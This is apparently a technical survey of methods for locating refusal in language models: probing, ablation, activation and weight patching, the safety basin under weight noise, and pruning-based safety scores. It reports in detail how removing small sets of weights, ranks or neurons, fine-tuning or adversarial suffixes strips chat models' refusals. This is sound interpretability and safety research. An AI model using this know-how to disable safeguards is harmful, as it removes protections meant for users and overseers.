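# Locating learned behaviors in language models by perturbing their weights

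## What it means to locate a behavior in a network, and four ways to try

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights store what it has learned. They are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Localization means finding which parts of the network hold a behavior, or which parts the behavior depends on. Refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests, is a convenient test case because developers add it deliberately, late in training, and often still have a copy of the model from before they did.

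Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block consists of heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron; some researchers write FFN) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and writes a fixed vector of its own in proportion. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as

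h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream between the layer's two blocks. Because the layers add, it makes sense to speak of the contribution of one component (a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron) and of taking that contribution out. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and picks the next token from those scores. The values that a component computes on a particular input are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights do not.

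Training has two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has had no special training to decline anything. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further on example answers, or on people's preferences between answers, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This second stage changes the weights but not the architecture, so the two models differ only by Δθ = θ_chat − θ_base. The weight changes that produce refusal are part of Δθ, mixed in with those that affect instruction following, tone and much else.

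### Readable, needed, or changed by training

Someone who asks where refusal is in a network could want to know at least three things: where an observer can detect that the request is harmful, which components affect the answer when changed, or which weights training changed to produce the refusal.

The answers can differ. Information can be present in a layer that has little influence on the output, and *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports one such early layer. Less obviously, a behavior can depend on a component that training never changed. Suppose the base model already had a head that carries a warning signal from the request to the position where the answer begins, and safety training only taught an earlier neuron to switch the signal on. Removing the head would stop the model from refusing, even though training never changed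 the head. The method in *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on this distinction. A component can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, while the weights that encode the ability are elsewhere.

### Four families of methods

Probing addresses readability. A researcher records the activation vector z at some place in the network for many prompts with known labels, harmful or harmless, and trains a small classifier on it:

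ŷ = softmax(W·z)

Training updates only W and leaves the model frozen. One forward pass per prompt records every layer, so most of the work is collecting labels and fitting one small classifier per location. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these techniques by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rates the causal evidence from probes as weak, since a property can be decodable without the model using it. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a poor probe that the property is absent. They also warn against powerful probes, which may compute the property themselves instead of finding it in the model, and this is why linear probes are preferred.

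Ablation addresses dependence. Let F be a single number that summarizes the behavior, for instance a refusal score. The researcher replaces a component's output o with zero or with its average over many prompts, written õ, and measures

ΔF = F(o ← õ) − F(o)

A common variant removes a direction instead of a component. If r is a vector of length one, the stream x becomes x − (x·r)r, which deletes the part of x along r and leaves the rest. Both methods require one forward pass per prompt for each component or direction removed. According to the documentation of the software library *reward-lens* (2026), setting a component to zero can put the network in a state that no real input produces, so some of the damage may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the component.

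Activation patching avoids part of that problem by using values from a real run. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it, and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If the activation was a and the copied value is a + δ, the effect is

Δ = F(a + δ) − F(a)

Copying from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether the component is sufficient to cause refusal, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Testing k components on n prompts takes on the order of n·k forward passes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing every head on 100 prompts takes 102,400 runs. Testing every neuron would take far more, because there are hundreds of thousands of them.

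Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

Δ ≈ ∇ₐF · δ

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the score of every component on a pair of prompts. This saves a great deal of computation, but the estimate can be badly wrong because it treats the network as linear between a and a + δ. The largest term it omits is ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the nonlinear response of the rest of the network to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so you can't tell whether a component's score is reliable by inspecting that component alone. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components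 accounted for 80% of the total error, which suggests checking a few scores exactly before trusting the ranking.

Weight perturbation is the remaining family. Here the researcher leaves the input and the activations alone and changes some of the weights by an amount Δθ:

ΔF = F(θ + Δθ) − F(θ) ≈ Σₚ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ

The sum on the right runs over the changed weights. This is the same first-order approximation as in attribution patching, but with the gradient taken with respect to weights instead of activations. The exact version requires one forward pass per prompt for each component perturbed, while the approximation requires one forward and backward pass per prompt to get the gradients of all weights. Repeating the measurement across the network gives a sensitivity map, which ranks layers, components or single weights by how much the behavior changes when each is perturbed.

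Much depends on where Δθ comes from. It can be random noise, or a step that the gradient picks out, or the difference between two models. With the last choice the method becomes weight patching, the one Sun and colleagues propose: copy component c's weights from the trained model into the base model and ask what fraction of the gap closes,

E(c) = [F(base with c from trained) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

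averaged over prompts. Of all the measures here, this one bears most directly on what training changed.

Random noise is equally likely to push F up or down, so to first order the average change in F is zero. A map therefore has to use either the size of the change or the damage that remains after averaging, which comes from curvature. If every weight in a component receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the spread of F is approximately σ·√(Σ gₚ²), where gₚ is the gradient of F with respect to weight p. If the standard deviation is instead ρ times each weight's own size, the spread is approximately ρ·√(Σ (θₚgₚ)²), where θₚ is the value of weight p. Only the second formula scales each gradient by the size of its weight, and this difference is large enough to reverse a ranking of components.

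### One product, several maps

The smallest network that can show this has two weights in a row, F = w₂·w₁·x. We set x = 1, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, so F = 1. For the last row of the table, we assume the base model had the same w₁ but w₂ = 2, and training raised w₂ to 10.

| Intervention | Change in F through w₁ | Change in F through w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weight to zero | −1 | −1 |
| Add 0.05 (absolute change) | +0.5 | +0.005 |
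| Add 5% of the weight (relative change) | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Copy the trained value into the base model | 0 | +0.8 |

Removing either weight breaks the chain, so the two are equally important under ablation. An equal absolute change to each makes w₁ look a hundred times as important as w₂, but only because w₁ is small and w₂ multiplies any change to it. An equal relative change makes them look equally important again. Copying weights attributes the whole behavior to w₂, the weight that training altered. A probe on the intermediate value w₁·x would recover x perfectly even if w₂ were zero and x had no effect on the output.

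These rows are all correct, but they answer different questions. The exception is the contrast between absolute and relative noise, which has little to do with the behavior. If the weights were w₁ = w₂ = 1, the network would compute exactly the same function, but the absolute-noise map would be flat. Real models can be rescaled in the same way. In the gated MLP blocks of many current models, multiplying the weights of one neuron's ungated input by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves every answer unchanged, but it changes how much damage a fixed amount of noise does in each place. An absolute-noise map can therefore reflect the arbitrary scale of the weights.

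Relative noise, which is scaled to the size of each weight, avoids that problem but introduces others. It never changes a weight of zero, even if changing that weight would strongly affect the behavior, and it changes large weights a lot even if safety training had nothing to do with their size. Noise scaled to the typical weight in a whole matrix falls between fixed-size noise and noise scaled to each weight. To compare two noise maps, a reader therefore needs to know the scale of the noise and what it is relative to.

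### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation itself fails on a different toy network. Two parallel units, u₁ and u₂, each contribute 1, and the output is capped at 1: F = min(1, u₁ + u₂). Removing either unit alone leaves F at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. An experimenter who removes only one unit at a time will therefore report that neither matters.

Gradients also fail, because at a sum of 2 the cap makes F flat and both first-order scores are exactly zero. For the same reason, slight noise on either unit doesn't change F. Restoring one unit at a time in the broken network does work, since either unit alone restores F in full. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry with logic gates. In an OR circuit, corrupting one input of a working network has no effect, but repairing one input of a corrupted network restores the output. In an AND circuit,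 corrupting either input stops the output, but repairing only one has no effect. Testing components in pairs would also expose the redundancy, but the 1,024 heads of the model above form 523,776 pairs, and more than two heads may be redundant with one another.

In that example, u₂ does the same thing whether or not u₁ is there. Language models can also self-repair, meaning that other components change what they do to compensate when one is removed. Suppose instead that F = u₁ + u₂ with u₂ = max(0, 1 − u₁). While u₁ = 1, u₂ outputs zero, but if u₁ is removed, u₂ turns on and makes up the whole loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer led another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would otherwise have been the natural explanation.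 *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair when single heads were ablated, for many heads in the later layers, but the repair was never complete. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that after three heads that copy a name to the output were removed from GPT-2 Small, two heads that normally work against such copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

So a large ablation effect is fair evidence that the behavior depends on a component, though ablation may put the network in an unnatural state, but a small effect is poor evidence against that dependence.

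### Measuring refusal

All of these formulas take F for granted. For refusal, choosing F is a substantial decision, and researchers use three main kinds of measure.

Keyword matching takes the least compute of the ways to judge whether a model refused. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a response counts as a successful jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, does not open with an error message and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This rule misses polite refusals in unusual words, and it counts a response as a refusal if it says "I'm sorry to hear that" and then gives full instructions. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared keyword matching with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the keywords flagged as refusals, 93.0% were real refusals, but the keywords missed 41 of the 94 refusals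 in the sample.

Studies that alter a model face a worse problem, because the keyword count is least dependable on models whose refusals the experimenter has changed. A model with too much noise in its weights may produce gibberish, and gibberish longer than ten characters counts as a jailbreak under the rule above. Milder edits can also distort the measure. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares keyword matching with a judge model before and after edits that suppress refusal. Agreement fell from κ = 0.73 to κ = 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two judge models agreed with each other at κ = 0.82.

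A judge model is a second language model that reads the request and the response and assigns a label. It can handle paraphrase, and in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o reached 94.0% accuracy against human labels. The difficulty is in defining the labels. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts a safe alternative as a refusal and has a separate label for unusable output, which is useful in any experiment with noise. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, and its judge and human labels disagreed only twice, both times over whether a refusal was partial or full. The judge's agreement with humans also varies by language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers agreed with the judge at κ = 0.85 or better in every Indic language tested except Telugu, where κ was 0.56. A published attack success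 rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model neither refused nor stayed safe, therefore depends on the judge, the label definitions and the language tested.

Neither measure has a usable gradient, because both work on finished text. First-order scores need a smooth number, and for refusal that is usually the refusal logit gap. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, define it at the first token of the answer as

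F = (mean logit of refusal openers such as "I" or "Sorry") − (mean logit of compliant openers such as "Sure" or "Here")

A positive gap predicts a refusal. Measuring the gap takes one forward pass and no generated text. In tests on three model families, its sign matched the model's response on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. Simpler versions do less well. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the probability of the single opener "I can't" ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

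Interventions make the gap less reliable, as they do keywords. Foo and Lee compared the sign of a close variant with labels of the full text on one model. The sign and the labels agreed on 81% of all items but on only 70% of outputs from the ablated model, where the gap tended to be near zero. Foo and Lee also found that similar drops in the gap accompanied very different changes in behavior across models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap fell by 7.10 and 75% of refusals turned into harmful answers, while in DeSTA it fell by 6.03 and none did, perhaps partly because DeSTA started with a higher gap.

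The opening words can also change while the decision stays the same. When Liu and colleagues ablated about 50 neurons selected by the gap, the form of the response changed on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, yet the model complied with only 3. The choice of opening words affects which components rank highest. Cutting the list of compliant openers from five to two kept 78% to 86% of the 50 top-ranked neurons, while substituting a different refusal token kept 30%.

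## Adding random noise to the weights of chat models

Adding random noise is the crudest way to perturb a model's weights, and it requires neither a gradient nor a second model. A researcher adds random numbers to the weights, sends the model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it still refuses. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with four open chat models. Small amounts of noise barely changed how often the models refused, but larger amounts abruptly eliminated the refusals. They named the region around the trained weights where refusals barely change the "safety basin".

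### The safety basin

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model and d for a random direction, a list with one Gaussian random number per weight. Peng and colleagues measured

f(α) = S(θ + α·d̂)

where S is the attack success rate and α sets the amount of noise. The hat marks a rescaling, which they did separately for each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖)·‖θᵢ‖

The double bars denote the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. After rescaling, the noise in each layer has the same norm as the layer's weights, so α = 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as the weights in every layer. This removes arbitrary differences of scale between layers, but not between neurons within a layer. Two-dimensional maps use a second random direction, θ + α·d̂₁ + β·d̂₂.

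The models were chat versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. At each of 20 steps along a direction, the model responded to the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, and keyword matching classified each response as a refusal or not. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for small α and then jumped. The basins differed in depth and width. They kept their shape when Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, replaced keyword matching, and when the models were tested on a second set of harmful requests. LLaMA2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

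Peng and colleagues contrast this with the effect of noise on capability. They tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. Accuracy changed gradually. The curves don't fully match the abstract's description of capability as peaking at the trained weights and declining from there. Abstract algebra also peaks at α = 0.2, and foreign policy does slightly better at 0.15 than at zero. These increases may be due to chance, although noise can raise the scores of a model trained to underperform. The comparison also covers only one model and one random direction.

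Part of the step may come from how Peng and colleagues measured refusal. Keyword matching labels each response as either a refusal or not, and the AdvBench requests are much alike. If the refusal logit gap starts out at a similar size on all 80 prompts and shrinks steadily as noise grows, it will reach zero on nearly all of them at about the same α. The attack success rate will then jump without any abrupt change inside the network. Exam questions vary more in difficulty, so a noisy model would start getting them wrong a few at a time. Plotting the gap against α would help to settle this, but Peng and colleagues scored only finished text.

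Their sample outputs from LLaMA2-7B-chat show that adding a noise direction to the weights can have a very different effect from subtracting it. At α = −0.25, the model solved a small arithmetic problem but also began to answer a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, which it normally refuses. At α = +0.25, it refused the virus request but responded that the arithmetic problem lacked information. At ±0.5, it produced meaningless fragments. With only one prompt of each kind, this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that refusal and arithmetic can fail separately under noise of the same size.

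### VISAGE, and what later studies did with it

To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduced each curve to a single score, VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation):

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and S(α) < S_max

Here E is the average and S_max is 100, the highest possible attack success rate. The tests stopped at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond it. Each score is an average over three random directions. In a trial with eight directions on LLaMA2, the average over three was already close to the final value.

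The condition S(α) < S_max excludes every point at which all attacks succeed. Taken literally, this means VISAGE measures a basin's depth and hardly measures its width. A narrow basin with vertical walls and a floor at zero would score 100, and so would a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and propose width as a separate measure for future work.

| Model | Attack success rate without noise, 520 prompts | VISAGE |
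|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct, with LLaMA2's system prompt | 0.38% | 90.40 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 |

All four models refuse almost everything when intact, yet their scores span 13 points. Peng and colleagues treat the score as a predictor of how easily fine-tuning will undo a model's safety. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning two models on harmful examples. After ten examples, LLaMA2 had an attack success rate of 85.2% and Vicuna 89.2%. After 100, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The order matches their VISAGE scores, but both models had lost nearly all their safety, and two models would fall in the predicted order half the time by chance. The paper also gives Vicuna a different score, 73.26, in another table, and the difference between its two scores is nearly as large as the gap between Vicuna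 and Mistral.

The basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. When Peng and colleagues deleted only the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) for an older Mistral model, 7B-instruct-v0.1, VISAGE fell from 74.11 to 20.78. Noise can also make a model safer. Four of six published jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, worked on the intact LLaMA2, but some copies with slight noise added to their weights resisted them much better.

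Later researchers used the basin in two ways. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, replaced the random directions with chosen ones. The first was the difference between a chat model and its base model, which they call the alignment direction. The second was the change in weights produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. They then measured how far each model could move before its safety failed:

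| Model | Limit along the alignment direction | Limit along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this a "narrow safety basin" and attribute the danger to movement at right angles to the alignment direction. A defense that penalizes such movement during fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% in their standard test on Llama-2. The explanation is less convincing than the result. By their own measurements, random directions are also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, yet models tolerate them well, so something other than the angle must make the harmful direction harmful.

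Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, used VISAGE to compare methods for keeping or restoring a model's refusals. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on ordinary instructions weakened its refusals and gave a score of 21.1. Two existing methods, Vaccine and SaLoRA, scored 28.8 and 32.1, and the paper's new method scored 56.1. The difference between SaLoRA and the new method was much clearer with noise than without it, when they gave harmful answers to 3.4% and 1.5% of requests. Bach and colleagues take a higher score to mean that a model stays safe over a wider range of noise, but the formula does not guarantee this.

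### From the whole model to one layer at a time

None of these curves shows where refusal is located, because the noise disturbs every layer at once and the experiment measures only the combined effect. A model with refusal in one layer could have the same basin as a model with refusal spread over 32.

Adding random noise also barely tests the directions that matter most. Peng and colleagues cite a formula for the typical cosine similarity between two random directions among n weights, √(2/(πn)). For 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001, so almost none of the noise points along any one direction chosen in advance, such as the one that harmful fine-tuning takes. A model can therefore tolerate a large random step and still fail after a small step in a harmful direction. The flat floor shows that safety survives typical noise, which is only one sense in which safety training could be deep.

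The obvious remedy is to add noise to one layer, leave the others alone, and repeat for every layer. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, did this in a study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They asked whether a damaged model fails to name the same pictures as 88 people who had had strokes. Their model was LLaVA 1.6, which feeds images into a 40-layer language model called Vicuna-13B. They changed each selected weight w by multiplicative Gaussian noise:

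w′ = w·(1 + ε), where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

For each layer, they selected 10% to 100% of the units and applied the noise to all the weights attached to them, including the weights in the normalization step, which rescales the vector before each block. They tried ten values of σ from 1.1 to 2.0. With 185 pictures and 50 random draws per setting, this came to 37 million naming attempts.

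Damage grew smoothly as the noise level σ increased, and the model spread its probability more evenly over the candidate words. The weakest noise settings lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the strongest left it at 10% to 25%. The results showed no abrupt change like the one at the edge of the safety basin, though averaging over many noise draws would smooth out abrupt changes that occur at different values of σ in different draws.

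Averaged over all doses, the model named about 25% of the pictures correctly when the noise was in the first six layers and about 80% when it was in the last. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to early disturbances passing through every later layer. A noise map of refusal would probably also show larger effects from noise in early layers, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that refusal is located there.

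Similarity to the patients followed a different pattern across layers. The correlation between how hard each picture was for the model and for the patients was about 0.10 with noise in layers 5 and 6, rose to 0.53 at layer 22 and fell to 0.42 at the last layer. Noise in the middle layers also did a moderate amount of damage, which alone could bring out differences between easy and hard pictures, so the high correlation at layer 22 does not by itself establish the paper's conclusion that this layer handles word meaning.

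They also sorted the noisy outputs by how evenly the model had spread its probability, a measure of overall damage. In early, middle and late layers, the types of error appeared in the same order as damage increased, from wrong words of related meaning to nonsense and empty outputs. The type of error therefore depended largely on the amount of damage, which for a given amount of noise depended on the layer. Comparisons between layers should be made at equal damage, not at equal σ.

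The mix of errors also depended on the software. Yang and colleagues wrote a second program to test four smaller models, which failed mostly by giving unrelated words. The original 13B model did the same when they ran it through that program, so they warn against comparing error types across the two sets of results.

They give several reasons for preferring noise to pruning, which deletes weights. Noise can be increased gradually to produce anything from slight to severe impairment. Pruning also alters the architecture, in their view, and setting activations to zero tends to cause collapse instead of gradual decline. They also claim that noise preserves the statistical structure of the weights, which is doubtful at the noise levels they use. About 18% of the selected weights change sign at σ = 1.1, and about 31% do at σ = 2.0. The average squared weight grows to between 2.2 and 5 times its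 original value. They did not test pruning for comparison.

### When noise destroys language in general

Keyword matching counts gibberish as a successful attack, since a model that can no longer write sentences can no longer refuse. Very little noise is enough to break a model this way, and the damage can be mistaken for a specific effect on refusal.

In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) damaged a model by changing a single weight. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among. LLaMA2-13B started at 5.865. Resetting one weight in the normalization step of its second layer to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity to 83,224. Multiplying the same weight by ten raised it to 4,363, while multiplying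 either of two other weights in that step by ten left it at about 5.86. Vicuna-13B is from the same family and the same size, so a few weights like this could account for part of the early-layer damage in the picture-naming study, although nobody has tested that.

The damage can also depend on disabling a small group of neurons together. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set the activations of neurons to zero and left the weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons out of more than a billion was enough to raise perplexity from 10 to about 22,400 and reduce the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where perplexity started at 13.5, it took four neurons. Zeroing any one of the four kept perplexity below 13.7, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed them. Zeroing three raised it to 30 at most, and zeroing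 all four raised it to 386,563.

Most of these neurons were in the MLP output matrices of the first and last layers. They stayed in the same places after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests that safety training did not create them. So if noise in those layers stops a model from refusing, the reason may have nothing to do with safety.

The first control is fluency. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B-chat on 80 harmless prompts and found that it stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction. Within that range the model lost its refusals while it could still write, so the edge of its basin is not simply the point where its output becomes gibberish. Beyond 0.4, the attack success rate means little. But fluency alone is too weak a test, because the model's arithmetic answer at α = +0.25 was clearly written but wrong, even though the problem was trivial.

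Researchers can detect that kind of failure by also giving the noisy model an unrelated task, such as arithmetic or exam questions, and comparing how fast accuracy and refusal fall as the noise increases. To correct for a layer's position, they can find the amount of noise in each layer that lowers task accuracy by, say, five points, and then compare refusal across layers at those amounts. If noise in one layer reduces refusal much more than noise in the others, that layer is a credible candidate for where refusal is located. If refusal falls about equally for all layers, the original map showed only how fragile each layer is.

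The remaining control is to add noise to randomly chosen weights, equal in number and size to the suspected ones and preferably from the same layer and type of matrix. This tests whether the selection matters. In LLaMA2-7B, Zhao and colleagues perturbed the 1% of weights that had changed least when they fine-tuned the model on six languages, and perplexity on Chinese text rose to 71,138. When they perturbed a random 1% instead, it was 6.76. The selection clearly mattered there, and the result also shows that a model can depend heavily on the weights that fine-tuning changes least.

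Random weights cannot replace the other two controls, however, because a random sample will nearly always miss a handful of critical neurons. When Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons from each of three models with 70 billion parameters or more, perplexity rose only gradually. If a list of "refusal weights" happens to include one weight on which all language depends, noise in that list will do far more harm than noise in a typical random sample, even if the list has nothing to do with refusal.

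As of December 2026, no published study appears to have added noise to a chat model one layer at a time and measured refusal. The closest is *XBreaking* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2025), an attack study that adds noise only in layers selected beforehand and uses a judge model to rate how harmful the answers are, not whether the model refused. It is therefore unknown whether the layers where noise most affects refusal differ from those that are generally fragile. Researchers trying to locate the behavior have tended to score individual weights and then perturb the highest-scoring ones.

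## Scoring single weights for their effect on safety

Adding noise to a whole layer can only show that something in the layer matters. A finer method scores each weight by how much changing it should change the behavior, then perturbs the highest-scoring weights to check. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for refusal in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. Later studies use their two scoring methods as baselines.

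### Two scores from pruning

Both scores come from research on pruning, where a low score marks a weight that the network can do without. Wei and colleagues looked for high scores instead. They computed the scores from 128 pairs, each containing an AdvBench request and Llama2-7B-chat's refusal. They call a single weight a "neuron", though most researchers use the word differently.

SNIP, the first score, starts from the loss L = −log p(refusal | request), which is low when the model considers the refusal likely. The score of a weight w is

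SNIP(w) = average over pairs of |w · ∂L/∂w|

This is a first-order score with an assumed change of −w, so it estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents opposite effects on different pairs from canceling out.

Wanda, the second score, needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input that the weight receives:

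Wanda(wᵢⱼ) = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

Here xⱼ contains the values at input j of the matrix for all tokens of the refusals. The product approximates how much the weight affects the output of its own matrix, whether or not that effect changes the answer. In the two-weight network from earlier, with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, SNIP (with F in place of the loss) gives both weights a score of 1, in agreement with ablation. Wanda gives w₁ a score of 0.1 and w₂ a score of 1, because it doesn't account for w₂ multiplying the output of w₁.

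### Subtracting what the model needs for everything else

Removing the weights that scored highest on either measure eliminated the refusals, but it also left the model useless. Average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, slightly below the roughly 0.375 expected from random guessing. Refusing a request requires interpreting it and writing a grammatical reply, so the weights needed for those abilities also score highly.

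Wei and colleagues therefore computed a second ranking, for utility, from ordinary instructions and answers. They selected the weights that were near the top of the safety ranking but not the utility ranking, a step they call set difference. Removing the selected weights, 2.4% of those in Llama2-7B-chat, raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from about zero to 0.92 and left accuracy at 0.51. The model lost about a third of its accuracy above chance, though they describe utility as mostly maintained.

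After smaller removals, of less than 1% of its weights, the 13B model still refused most plain requests. But adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimized to defeat refusals, succeeded 82% to 92% of the time. The intact model had resisted all the suffixes in the test.

The low-rank version, ActSVD, divides each weight matrix W into directions instead of single numbers. It multiplies W by the recorded activations X and uses singular value decomposition on the product to find perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered by how much of the output lies along each. The part of W that writes along one direction, uₖuₖᵀW, is called a rank, and a matrix in the 7B model has up to 4,096 of them. The method finds the main directions for refusals and for ordinary answers, then isolates the part of the refusal ranks perpendicular to the ordinary ones.

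This separated the two abilities better. Removing a component of rank at most six from each matrix of the 7B model raised the attack success rate to 0.71 and left accuracy unchanged at 0.58. The abilities were harder to separate in the 13B model, where the attack success rate stayed between 0.30 and 0.41 while accuracy was at least 0.60, and reached 0.91 only when accuracy fell to 0.52.

The paper is best known for concluding that about 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks are critical for safety. These figures are close to the limits of the search, since the main comparisons covered removals of less than 3% of weights and fewer than 100 ranks. The experiments show that removing this much is enough to undermine safety, but not that refusal occupies this much of the network. Six ranks out of 4,096 would be 0.15%. The scoring and the tests used different requests from the same benchmark, and refusals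 were identified by keyword matching.

Two comparisons support the rankings. Deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores from the 7B model left its accuracy largely stable and made it slightly more resistant to attack, whereas deleting a random 10% of weights reduced accuracy to below 0.5. Set difference also outperformed ranking attention heads by probe accuracy. Probes on more than half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, so a high probe score did little to narrow down which heads to select.

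If these weights hold refusal, freezing them during later training should protect it. Wei and colleagues froze different shares of the top safety weights and fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions:

| Share of all weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
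| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing the weights whose removal eliminates refusals helped only when the fine-tuning was very brief. A model can therefore lose its refusals through fine-tuning even if those weights don't change. One suggested explanation is that training creates new paths around the frozen weights.

### Neurons that respond to every harmful request

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, score whole rows or columns of weight matrices, which they call neurons. (This is not the team that damaged LLaMA2-13B through a single weight.) The importance of a neuron N for a request x is

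‖h without N (x) − h(x)‖

where h is the representation after the neuron's layer. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold for every harmful request in a test set. The definition involves no harmless requests, so a neuron that is active on all text can qualify.

The effect was still fairly specific to safety. Deactivating about 0.5% of neurons raised Llama2-7B-Chat's average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests from 4.2% to 87.2%, while deactivating the same number of random neurons raised it to 6.0%. The model's average score on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 36.5 to 34.8, compared with 35.6 when random neurons were deactivated. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments of Wei and colleagues, in which removing the top safety weights without first excluding those important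 for utility destroyed the model.

In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention blocks, although these blocks have fewer than half as many parameters as the MLP blocks. Zhao and colleagues reason that recognizing a threat requires understanding, which they associate with attention, and little stored knowledge, which they associate with the MLPs. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. To save time, they approximate an attention neuron's importance by the change in how much each position attends to the others, and an MLP neuron's importance by the change in the block's output. These two quantities are not on a common scale. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code keeps the top 1,000 neurons in each query, key and value matrix of the attention blocks and the top 2,000 in each of two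 MLP matrices. The 77% therefore depends partly on cutoffs chosen by hand.

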